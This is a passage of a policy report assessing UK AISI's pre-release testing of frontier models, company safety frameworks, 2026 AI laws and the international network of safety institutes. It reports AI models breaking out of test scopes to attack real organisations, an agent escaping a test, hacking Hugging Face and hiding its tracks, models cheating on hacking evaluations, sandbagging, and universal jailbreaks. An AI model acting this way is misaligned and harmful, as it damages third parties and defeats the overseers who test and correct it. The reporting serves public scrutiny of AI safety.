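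AISI has no power to stop a release, so the developer decides what to do about a bad result. When the companies asked in early 2024 what would happen if AISI found a flaw, the government told the Financial Times that it would share findings "as appropriate" and that it expected developers to act on any risks before launch, as quoted in MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*.

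AISI acknowledged this limit in *Our First Year*, where Ilott and Leung wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a particular model. They described the tests as evidence to help governments decide "if, when and how to intervene". They also said that AISI could not publish all its results because many contain sensitive material. Outsiders therefore see only the findings that AISI thinks are safe to release.

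### A slow start in 2024

AISI announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before deployment. *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a summary of a Financial Times report, says that AISI had access to Google's then-unreleased Gemini Ultra around the same time. It also says that no policy prevented a company from releasing a model found risky in testing.

Other developers were slower. Politico reported in the spring that leading companies had still not let AISI examine their new models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Some commentators accused the companies of breaking a promise to allow it. That accusation goes too far if it refers to the written statement, which contained no such promise, but it is fairer if it refers to what Sunak had told the public.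 The companies asked for comment did not deny agreeing to such tests, which counts slightly against the companies.

The companies had practical reasons for caution. A developer may not settle on the final version of a model until shortly before launch, so an early test may examine a version that customers never use, while a late one may delay the product. A company might also have to repeat the tests for every government that asked. An April 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes partly addressed this duplication by committing them to run joint tests and share access to models.

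In May 2024 AISI published a snapshot of results from its tests of leading models, covering hacking, chemistry, biology and the abilities of AI agents. Later that year the two institutes published reports on two named models, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (19 November) and OpenAI's o1 (18 December). They had tested both models before deployment but published the results only after the models were on sale.

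By its first anniversary in November 2024, AISI had evaluated 16 models. Ilott and Leung named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with AISI on testing their most advanced systems. AISI did not say how many of the 16 it had tested before release, and it also tests models that are already on the market, as any customer could.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

By December 2025 the total had passed 30 models, again with no split between tests before and after release. Beaumont, then AISI's director, wrote that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on preventing biological misuse had uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. Some were new universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. A separate exercise on AI agents with the security company Grey Swan recorded 62,000 vulnerabilities, though that number reflects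 the size of the exercise as much as how vulnerable the agents were.

techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises the most sobering result of the first two years, which is that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. The trends report also tracked abilities. Success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, and 2025 was the first year in which a model completed an expert-level task.

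At that point AISI still thought frontier models struggled with realistic cyber attacks that require success at several stages. But by the spring of 2026, two models had completed one of its multi-stage attack simulations. The second, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also solved 71.4% of expert-level tasks in a set of 95 hacking exercises, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This is the best argument for testing each new model early, because a government relying on a report from the previous winter would have underestimated what the models could do.

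AISI's list of its publications shows which models it has examined by name. These are the main entries:

| Published | Model | What AISI reported |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Test before deployment, with the American institute |
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | Test before deployment, with the American institute |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Tests for misaligned behaviour, in the case of Opus 4.5 on a pre-release version |
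| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Significant improvement on multi-stage attack simulations |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Second model to complete a multi-stage simulation |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot, a Chinese developer) | Behind the leading closed American models on hacking, in a joint test with CAISI, the renamed American institute |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | More unsanctioned attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models |

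Most of the tests on the list are of Anthropic and OpenAI models. Microsoft agreed to work with AISI on high-risk capabilities in May 2026, two and a half years after Bletchley. The list includes no named pre-release test of a model from Amazon, Inflection, Meta, Mistral or xAI, though AISI may have done such tests without publishing them.

The test scores can also be hard to interpret. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, which can inflate scores. AISI has also studied "sandbagging", where a model hides its abilities during a test and may score lower as a result.

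A worse failure became public on 28 July 2026. AISI had set Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The testers had deliberately left the internet connection on, as was their standard practice. Anthropic reported that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* gives a total of 19 attacks on real targets, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

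AISI itself disclosed the incident on 4 August, and it no longer leaves internet access on by default. The episode supports both sides of the argument about outside testing. The tests exposed behaviour that anyone deploying these models would want to know about, but they also harmed outsiders. The safety of giving testers deep access to a model with its safeguards off depends on the precautions they take.

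### The American rules of 2026

Through all this, the companies had remained free to decide whether to give AISI access to their models. Sunak, by then out of office, still supported this arrangement in November 2025. He told the columnist Parmy Olson that the companies were "working really well" with the researchers in London and that the right thing was "not to regulate" (Olson 2025, *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*). Within a year, the American government had taken much of that decision away from the companies.

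By early May 2026, Microsoft, Google's parent, Alphabet, and xAI had agreed to give American officials early access to new models for national security testing. *'Dangerous' Mythos Is Showcasing London's AI Skills* (Olson, 2026) argued that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI. That was a fair point about expertise, but American companies owned the models and were subject to American law.

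In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government would see the top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department was worried that users could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as a licensing system in practice.

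The controls were brief, but they showed that the US government could cut off foreign users' access to an American model at short notice, and Britain had no exemption.

### Six weeks without dependable access

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, available only to approved partners. It did not give AISI access to the model before the launch. Kelly (2026) noted in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and that similar American organisations did get access.

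Anthropic announced that only American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to add partners at home and abroad. Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office's bland response that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". AISI did test OpenAI's new Astra model that same week, so at first the problem seemed limited to one company or even one product.

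On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

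A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were protected before partners received the models, and the models came from "American companies". The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

The security argument has some force, but it is weaker for AISI than for the public. If a model can find weaknesses in widely used software, there is a case for letting defenders repair the most important systems before more people get access to it. But AISI is a government body in an allied country and had handled such models for years. The claim about policy is also hard to reconcile with earlier tests. AISI had tested Astra only weeks before, and had tested o1 alongside the Americans rather than after them. Perhaps American officials had reviewed some of the other models first without saying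 so, but Britain could not plan around a rule that nobody had announced.

According to Stan, Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

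AISI could still test generally released models as a customer, but only after launch and in less depth. By then everyone else could use them too, including the people whose misuse AISI was trying to anticipate. AISI lost more with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had not put the model on general sale and AISI could not buy access.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a sign of a softer American stance on international work on AI safety. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, an unusual step for a president who had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements.

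Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the change in London on 12 October. The Telegraph said that Narayan had lobbied for it. Narayan also credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models but would not promise that it would be permanent. The Next Web's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026) quotes Narayan as saying that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

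It is too early to tell how well the restored access works. By 26 October, two weeks after Narayan's speech, AISI had published no test of a model released since the reversal. That is weak evidence of trouble, because AISI often publishes weeks after a test and sometimes not at all.

### Was access granted?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which were building many of the most capable models, all let governments test models before release. Sunak's forecast that governments and companies would test new models together before release is therefore *borne out*. AISI began such tests within about three months of the summit and published two of them by the end of 2024, so it also met the deadline. A stricter scorer could reasonably rate the forecast only partly borne out, because the public record of these tests covers only a few of the ten companies.

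Wired's doubt that American companies would willingly hand valuable things to a British body is *not borne out*. They did so, including unreleased models and at least one with safeguards disabled. The obstacle in September 2026 was the American government, not the firms' willingness, so those events don't support Wired's doubt, though they may appear to.

The plan for a register is *not borne out* either. The November statement left it out, and AISI has not published one since.

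The summit was only partly responsible for this access. The three leading companies had promised it in June 2023, and the taskforce that became AISI already existed. The summit made the taskforce permanent, brought more companies into the discussion and created a public expectation of access that later made refusals newsworthy. Without it, AISI might still have tested Claude and GPT models, though probably with less money and a weaker claim on the companies' time.

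### Was access dependable?

The expectation that Britain would have reliable privileged access is *not borne out*. Britain began to get access in 2024, though unevenly. The arrangement then worked fairly well for about a year and a half, until a decision in Washington cut off access for several weeks. Lobbying restored it, but the minister who secured its return would not guarantee that it would last.

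Marles's warning that voluntary commitments need more accountability to mean anything is *partly borne out*. The commitments produced real tests even though there was no penalty for breaking them, which is more than the warning allowed for. But nobody had to explain publicly why AISI missed a model. A British law would have solved only some of this. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not order the White House to let an American company comply, and a company facing conflicting demands might leave the British market.

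### Did a test ever change a release?

Whether AISI's testing changed anything depends on how large a change one means, but its findings did lead developers to repair safeguards. Beaumont wrote that the work had produced "concrete mitigations", and Narayan said in December 2025 that testers and developers found vulnerabilities and fixed them "before they are widely used". Both had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since a company gains nothing by ignoring a flaw that a friendly tester has shown it in private.

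No company is publicly known to have delayed, restricted or cancelled a model because of an AISI test. The biggest restriction of 2026, the withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, came from the US Commerce Department. A company might have quietly held a model back after bad AISI test results, but outsiders would not necessarily know because so much of AISI's work is unpublished.

The expectation that tests would change releases is therefore *partly borne out*, because of the repairs. Sunak's larger aim, to work with partners "to ensure AI systems are safe before they are released", has not been met. Two years after that speech, AISI could still break the safeguards of every system it had tested, and companies kept releasing new systems.

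## Did company promises hold, or did law have to follow?

AISI could not stop a release, so unless a law applied, the response to a bad test result depended on the developer's own safety policy. In the autumn of 2023, Sunak was willing to rely on such policies for a while, which several commentators on the summit thought was a mistake.

### What people expected in 2023

Sunak defended his promise "not to rush to regulate" by arguing that nobody can write sensible laws for a technology they don't yet understand. He agreed that companies should not assess their own safety, but he thought a state institute could do it with their cooperation. His argument has some merit, because a company can rewrite a safety policy within days when a new danger appears, while Parliament may need years to amend a statute.

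IPPR, a centre-left London think tank, used the same homework metaphor to reach the opposite conclusion. PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit* quotes its warning that self-regulation could put "unwarranted trust in powerful corporations" and risk "runaway market dominance". IPPR compared AI with finance, where governments overhauled the rules only after the 2008 crash. Both sides wanted somebody outside the companies to check their work, but they disagreed about whether the checker needed legal powers.

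Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted national regulation to go ahead at once. Yoshua Bengio asked governments to register and license the largest models, starting small. Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, told PoliticsHome that the government should publish an analysis of the gaps in existing regulation.

Two Oxford academics made the boldest predictions, in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the idea that nobody understands AI "overly bleak". He pointed out that Europe's 1995 data protection directive included rules on automated decisions, long before the current technology existed. He predicted that a government that waits will "only regulate reactively". Matthias Holweg of the Saïd Business School thought companies would rather comply with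 one global standard than several. He therefore expected British rules to be irrelevant to most of them, and regulation to be "decided between the US lawmakers, the EU, and the big tech firms".

### The policies of 2023

Britain's guide to good practice listed 42 safety measures. The seven companies answered it with the policies they published just before the summit.

The most influential idea in these policies is older than the summit. METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI models can do, introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy earlier in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a company with such a policy names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it and tests its models against that threshold. A model that reaches the threshold must have stronger safeguards, and if the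 company cannot provide them, it must stop developing or deploying the model.

Anthropic, for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI has two levels for each type of danger it tracks. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

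Britain's request usefully gave outsiders seven documents to compare. But the companies had not promised Britain that they would keep the policies in place, and the government had no way to object if they changed them.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

At the next summit, in Seoul, companies turned the idea into a public promise with a deadline. On 21 May 2024 the British government published the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had signed. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names most of them, including the large American developers, Mistral and Cohere, two organisations from the Gulf, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Four more companies had joined by February 2025, when the UK government last updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

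*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight commitments and quotes the most important ones. The signatories promised to:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them;
- explain what they would do if a model reached a threshold;
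- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

They also promised to publish a safety framework, their name for a policy of this kind, by the Paris summit in February 2025.

The fourth promise is remarkable because a company that keeps it may have to abandon a product it has spent heavily on. It is also much more specific than anything the companies had accepted at Bletchley. However, each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them, so the companies were still judging their own compliance.

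When a reporter asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and were "a historic first", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Who published a framework

The deadline seems to have pushed companies that were already inclined to comply to publish their safety policies. METR's first comparison of these policies, in August 2024, covered three companies. By March 2025, a few weeks after the Paris summit, METR counted twelve companies with a published policy. Some had finished theirs only in the week of the summit.

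In December 2025 the number of signatories with a published frontier safety policy was still twelve out of twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. Inflection's place on that list is odd because it was one of the seven companies that had given Britain a policy in 2023. Of the other two signatories, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

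None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) had published a framework, and neither had Mistral, a French company that had joined the testing session at Bletchley. No signatory faced a penalty for missing the deadline.

Publishing something is also a low bar. METR checked which of the twelve policies contain the usual elements:

| Element | Policies that contain it, out of 12 |
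|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use a model | 12 |
| Security to stop theft of a model's weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The Seoul commitments call for thresholds and a promise to halt, so these rows matter most. Only six companies have thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi company. A looser count that accepts a condition for halting either one would add Amazon, xAI and Magic, a small American developer. Even then, fewer than half of the twenty signatories have a policy that contains the main parts of what they promised.

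### What reviewers found in the frameworks

The most detailed review comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

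Those low scores are measured against a severe standard. Nuclear engineers have had decades to learn how reactors fail, and nobody has had that long with frontier AI. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies already do. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The novelty of the field can't explain that gap, since each of those practices is already in use at one or more developers.

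The detailed findings explain why the promises are hard to check:

- No company scored above 25% for saying how much risk it would accept. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.
- Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet identified.
- On loss of control, companies mostly describe research they hope to do.
- Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

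Most frameworks also leave companies discretion over important decisions. A company "may consider" a pause, or will act "as appropriate". xAI's framework describes procedures that the company "may utilize". An outsider cannot show that a company has broken a commitment worded this way.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had been revised to be less specific or less demanding without a clear justification. All twelve companies say they will update their policies, and they should, because testers keep learning. But unless a company publishes a list of changes with its reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from an unjustified weakening. Several companies also judge their risks partly by comparison with competitors' models, so if one developer lowers its standards, others have an excuse to follow.

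These scores measure what companies have written down, and their practice may be better or worse. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance, but most signatories had made no such promise.

The expectation that companies would keep their promises is *partly borne out*. The largest American developers published policies, most of which contain real thresholds. But eight of the twenty signatories missed the deadline and had still not published a proper framework ten months later, and most of the published frameworks are too vague to show whether a company has kept its word.

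### The laws of 2026

By December 2026 the EU and three American states had passed laws on frontier AI, though two of the state laws had not yet taken effect.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines and inspections since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
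| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

In the EU, a developer can show that it complies with the Act by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. One criterion addresses a weakness of the voluntary policies by requiring companies to define "measurable" levels of risk.

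The European Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a developer 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that such tests fall outside the EU's AI Act because it exempts research.

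California's law mainly makes large developers keep promises they write themselves. A developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, which must also cover models it uses only internally. Breaking the framework can cost up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as one. The law also gives a company's lawyers a perverse incentive to make the next version vaguer, because a framework that promises little is hard to violate.

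New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the state has already opened a register for them, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits would show whether companies do what their frameworks say, a question the voluntary system left open, but the first audits are more than a year away.

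Holweg's forecast was correct. The EU, American legislators and the companies themselves wrote the rules that matter, and the EU and California both built on frameworks the companies had drafted. Holweg was probably thinking more of Congress than of the legislatures in California, New York and Illinois, but the wording covers them. The view that everyone would look to the EU's Act as the global standard has proved less accurate, since the three states wrote their own laws.

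Bengio got part of what he wanted, though late and in another country. He had asked for models to be registered, but New York registers developers, and none of the four laws requires a licence.

### What Britain did not enact

Britain has no such law, although both main parties' governments have had time to pass one. Before the 2024 election, the Commons science committee said that the next government must be ready to legislate if it found gaps in regulators' powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the first King's Speech after the party won contained a similar commitment.

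More than two years later, the government had not introduced a bill to do this (Rough, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to make some regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but by October they had not used these powers. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee was mostly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress. It also said that powerful developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to prevent harm, and this applies to frontier models too.

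In the summer of 2026, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped from a test, broke into the machine learning company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. The British government responded by announcing a team to deal with incidents caused by AI agents. The team may well be useful, but it can only start work after something has gone wrong.

Mittelstadt's prediction that the government would only regulate reactively is therefore *borne out* for Britain, though it slightly overestimated the government, which has reacted to frontier models without regulating them. Sunak's statement that Britain would not rush to regulate is also *borne out*, under his own party and then under Labour. This does not show that waiting was wise, and by late 2026 a committee of MPs had concluded that it could not go on.

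### Ten gaps

On 13 October 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The next day the committee announced a long-term inquiry (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

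The first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November. In it, MPs from three parties praised AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise. But they stressed that it is not a regulator. They pointed out that companies which cooperate only by choice may refuse to show AISI a model before launch or may keep an incident to themselves, and that nothing obliges a company to act if AISI disputes its view that a model is safe. The White House had already shown in September that access was not guaranteed, when it asked developers to hold new models back from AISI.

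The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

1. Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. Officials have no legal power to obtain access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify companies' claims about safety.
4. Controls on training, on containment and on companies' internal use of unreleased models are too weak.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before a release.
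6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. The government cannot restrict or halt a deployment.
8. Safeguards are insufficient for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. People harmed by AI lack adequate means of redress.
10. Whistleblowers lack sufficient protection.

The eighth gap matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall. The MPs noted that Chinese companies are releasing more and more of these models.

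The foreign laws address at least seven of the ten gaps, at least partly. The EU's Code requires risk levels to be measurable, and the Commission can inspect models and restrict their sale. Illinois will require independent audits. California's law covers internal use, incident reports and whistleblowers. Most of what the MPs want therefore has a precedent abroad, though much of it is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

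The committee did not think a single law would be enough, so it suggested combining five approaches: targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It also accepted the main difficulty, that most of the companies concerned are American or Chinese and beyond Parliament's reach.

The report supports much of IPPR's 2023 warning, which is *partly borne out*. British policy did trust companies to write their own rules and judge whether they had kept them. But because AISI also ran tests, the companies were never the only judges, and it is hard to say whether self-regulation contributed to market dominance.

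### A company asks for law and a minister declines

The same month, one of the companies, Anthropic, asked for binding rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation for frontier developers. Amodei wanted mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, as well as evaluators working inside the companies. Governments would be able to block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

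This weakens the case that voluntary policies are enough, because Anthropic had the best-rated one. A promise to stop puts a company at a serious disadvantage if its competitors carry on, whereas a law would bind them too. That is also a reason to treat the proposal with some suspicion, and David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, called it "regulatory capture".

In Britain, Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, moved some way towards the committee's position on 30 November. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he read MPs a letter from AISI, which thought, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He then offered four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification of how developers manage risk, and the use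 of AI for good. He intended them to start a conversation before Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and he announced no bill.

Six days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a domestic law altogether. He argued that Britain might regulate and "as a result of that" lose access to the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

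The events of September strengthen this argument. According to Constantin, British officials also fear that a new regulator could cost AISI its early access to American models. But Reynolds's point applies much better to some of the ten gaps than to others. A company might well withhold a model rather than submit it to a compulsory British test. It is much less likely to leave the country over a duty to report serious incidents or a ban on punishing whistleblowers, since California already imposes both. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

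In 2023 Holweg said that British rules would not matter to most AI companies, and in 2026 Reynolds, a British minister, gave much the same reason for not writing any. Bennett's wish for immediate national regulation was still unmet after three years, and according to Reynolds it will remain unmet.

### How much the laws owe to Bletchley

The summit had little to do with the decisions to legislate. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and American states have their own reasons to regulate companies operating within their borders. Neither the Declaration nor the Seoul commitments contain anything like the laws' fines, whistleblower protections or audits.

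California and the EU both require companies to write a safety framework, a practice that became normal across the industry partly because of the summits. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, so these three would probably have had policies anyway. The evidence that the summits mattered comes from the companies that followed, such as Amazon, Microsoft and G42, many of which published frameworks only as the Seoul deadline approached. By the time California passed its law, most large American developers had already published a framework, which made it easier to require one.

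California would probably have regulated frontier AI without Bletchley, so the summit deserves very little credit for the existence of these laws. It deserves some credit for their form, because without it officials might have written a list of duties themselves.

If Britain eventually legislates, the summit will have a stronger claim to credit for that law. Burnham told MPs that his intervention came partly from AISI, which he credited Sunak with founding.

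## Did other countries build institutes, and do these work together?

When the British government launched AISI on 2 November 2023, it quoted Sunak's forecast that the institute would "act as a global hub on AI safety". In the same press release, it said Britain was "in prime position to become the home of AI safety" and announced partnerships with Singapore and the new American institute. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, said the British and American institutes would work "together in lockstep". Germany said only that it was "interestedly taking notice".

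Most governments have little idea what the few companies building the most powerful AI are doing. One of Chatham House's conditions for success was therefore that the summit and the institute offer "models to help address AI knowledge gaps in world governments", meaning examples that other states could copy.

Some reporters wrote that the United States had upstaged Britain before the British institute opened. Sunak had revealed the plan for it on 26 October, but Raimondo announced the American institute on the first day of the summit, a day before the British launch.

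### The institutes that followed

Japan founded an institute in February 2024. At the Seoul summit that May, ten countries and the EU issued a statement of intent to link their institutes in a network. These were the same governments that had backed the testing statement on Bletchley's second day, which is good evidence that the network grew out of that session. When the network began work in November 2024, Kenya had joined, and Germany and Italy had no seats of their own.

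*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the network's three joint tests, based on the reports of those tests. The last column of this table uses its counts.

| Member | Institute | Known money and staff | Joint tests in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AISI, November 2023 | £100 million for the taskforce it grew out of | 3 |
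| United States | CAISI, November 2023 | $10 million allocated in March 2024 | 1 |
| Japan | February 2024 | About 23 staff | 1 |
| Singapore | May 2024, from a centre founded in 2022 | S$10 million a year | 3 |
| European Union | AI Office, May 2024 | Part of the European Commission, with legal powers over developers | 1 |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | 0 |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Plans for at least 30 staff and 10 to 20 billion won a year | 1 |
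| France | January 2025 | Involves existing bodies such as the national metrology laboratory | 1 |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million over four years | 2 |
| Kenya | In the network since November 2024 | Permanent team, no known computing power of its own | 0 |

Most published institute budgets are between 5 and 15 million US dollars a year. That pays for a few dozen people and some computing time, which is enough to test models that anyone can download, but it doesn't give an institute access to companies' unreleased models. Only the British and American institutes have a public record of testing unreleased models, although the EU can now demand access by law.

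None of the ten exists only on paper, but an institute's founding date is a poor guide to its work. Australian government scientists ran models in two joint tests before their government had announced an institute. Canada has had an institute and a budget since 2024, but does not appear in the reports of the joint tests as having run a model. India announced an institute in January 2025, to be spread across universities and other partners, and has stayed outside the network.

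The expectation that institutes would spread was *borne out*. Bletchley deserves a good part of the credit for the institutes in Japan, Canada and South Korea, which had nothing similar before. It deserves less for Singapore's, which is a renamed older research centre, and very little for the EU's AI Office, which exists to enforce the AI Act.

### The first two joint tests

The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, along with a pilot test. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, on three benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). The American institute ran one benchmark, a general knowledge test, in 14 languages, and the model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The other members gave "input", which the report on the pilot doesn't describe.

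The second exercise, in February 2025, was much larger. It tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, using 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, more than 130,000 prompts on cybersecurity and 40 hacking tasks for AI agents, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Singapore led the language part with Japan and ran the main tests, while Britain led the cybersecurity part.

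The testers wanted to know whether a model's safeguards hold when someone asks for something harmful in a language such as Farsi or Telugu. They also wanted to know whether a second AI model could grade the answers, because having people judge thousands of replies in Kiswahili is slow and expensive. To test this, institutes had native speakers check the automatic grades.

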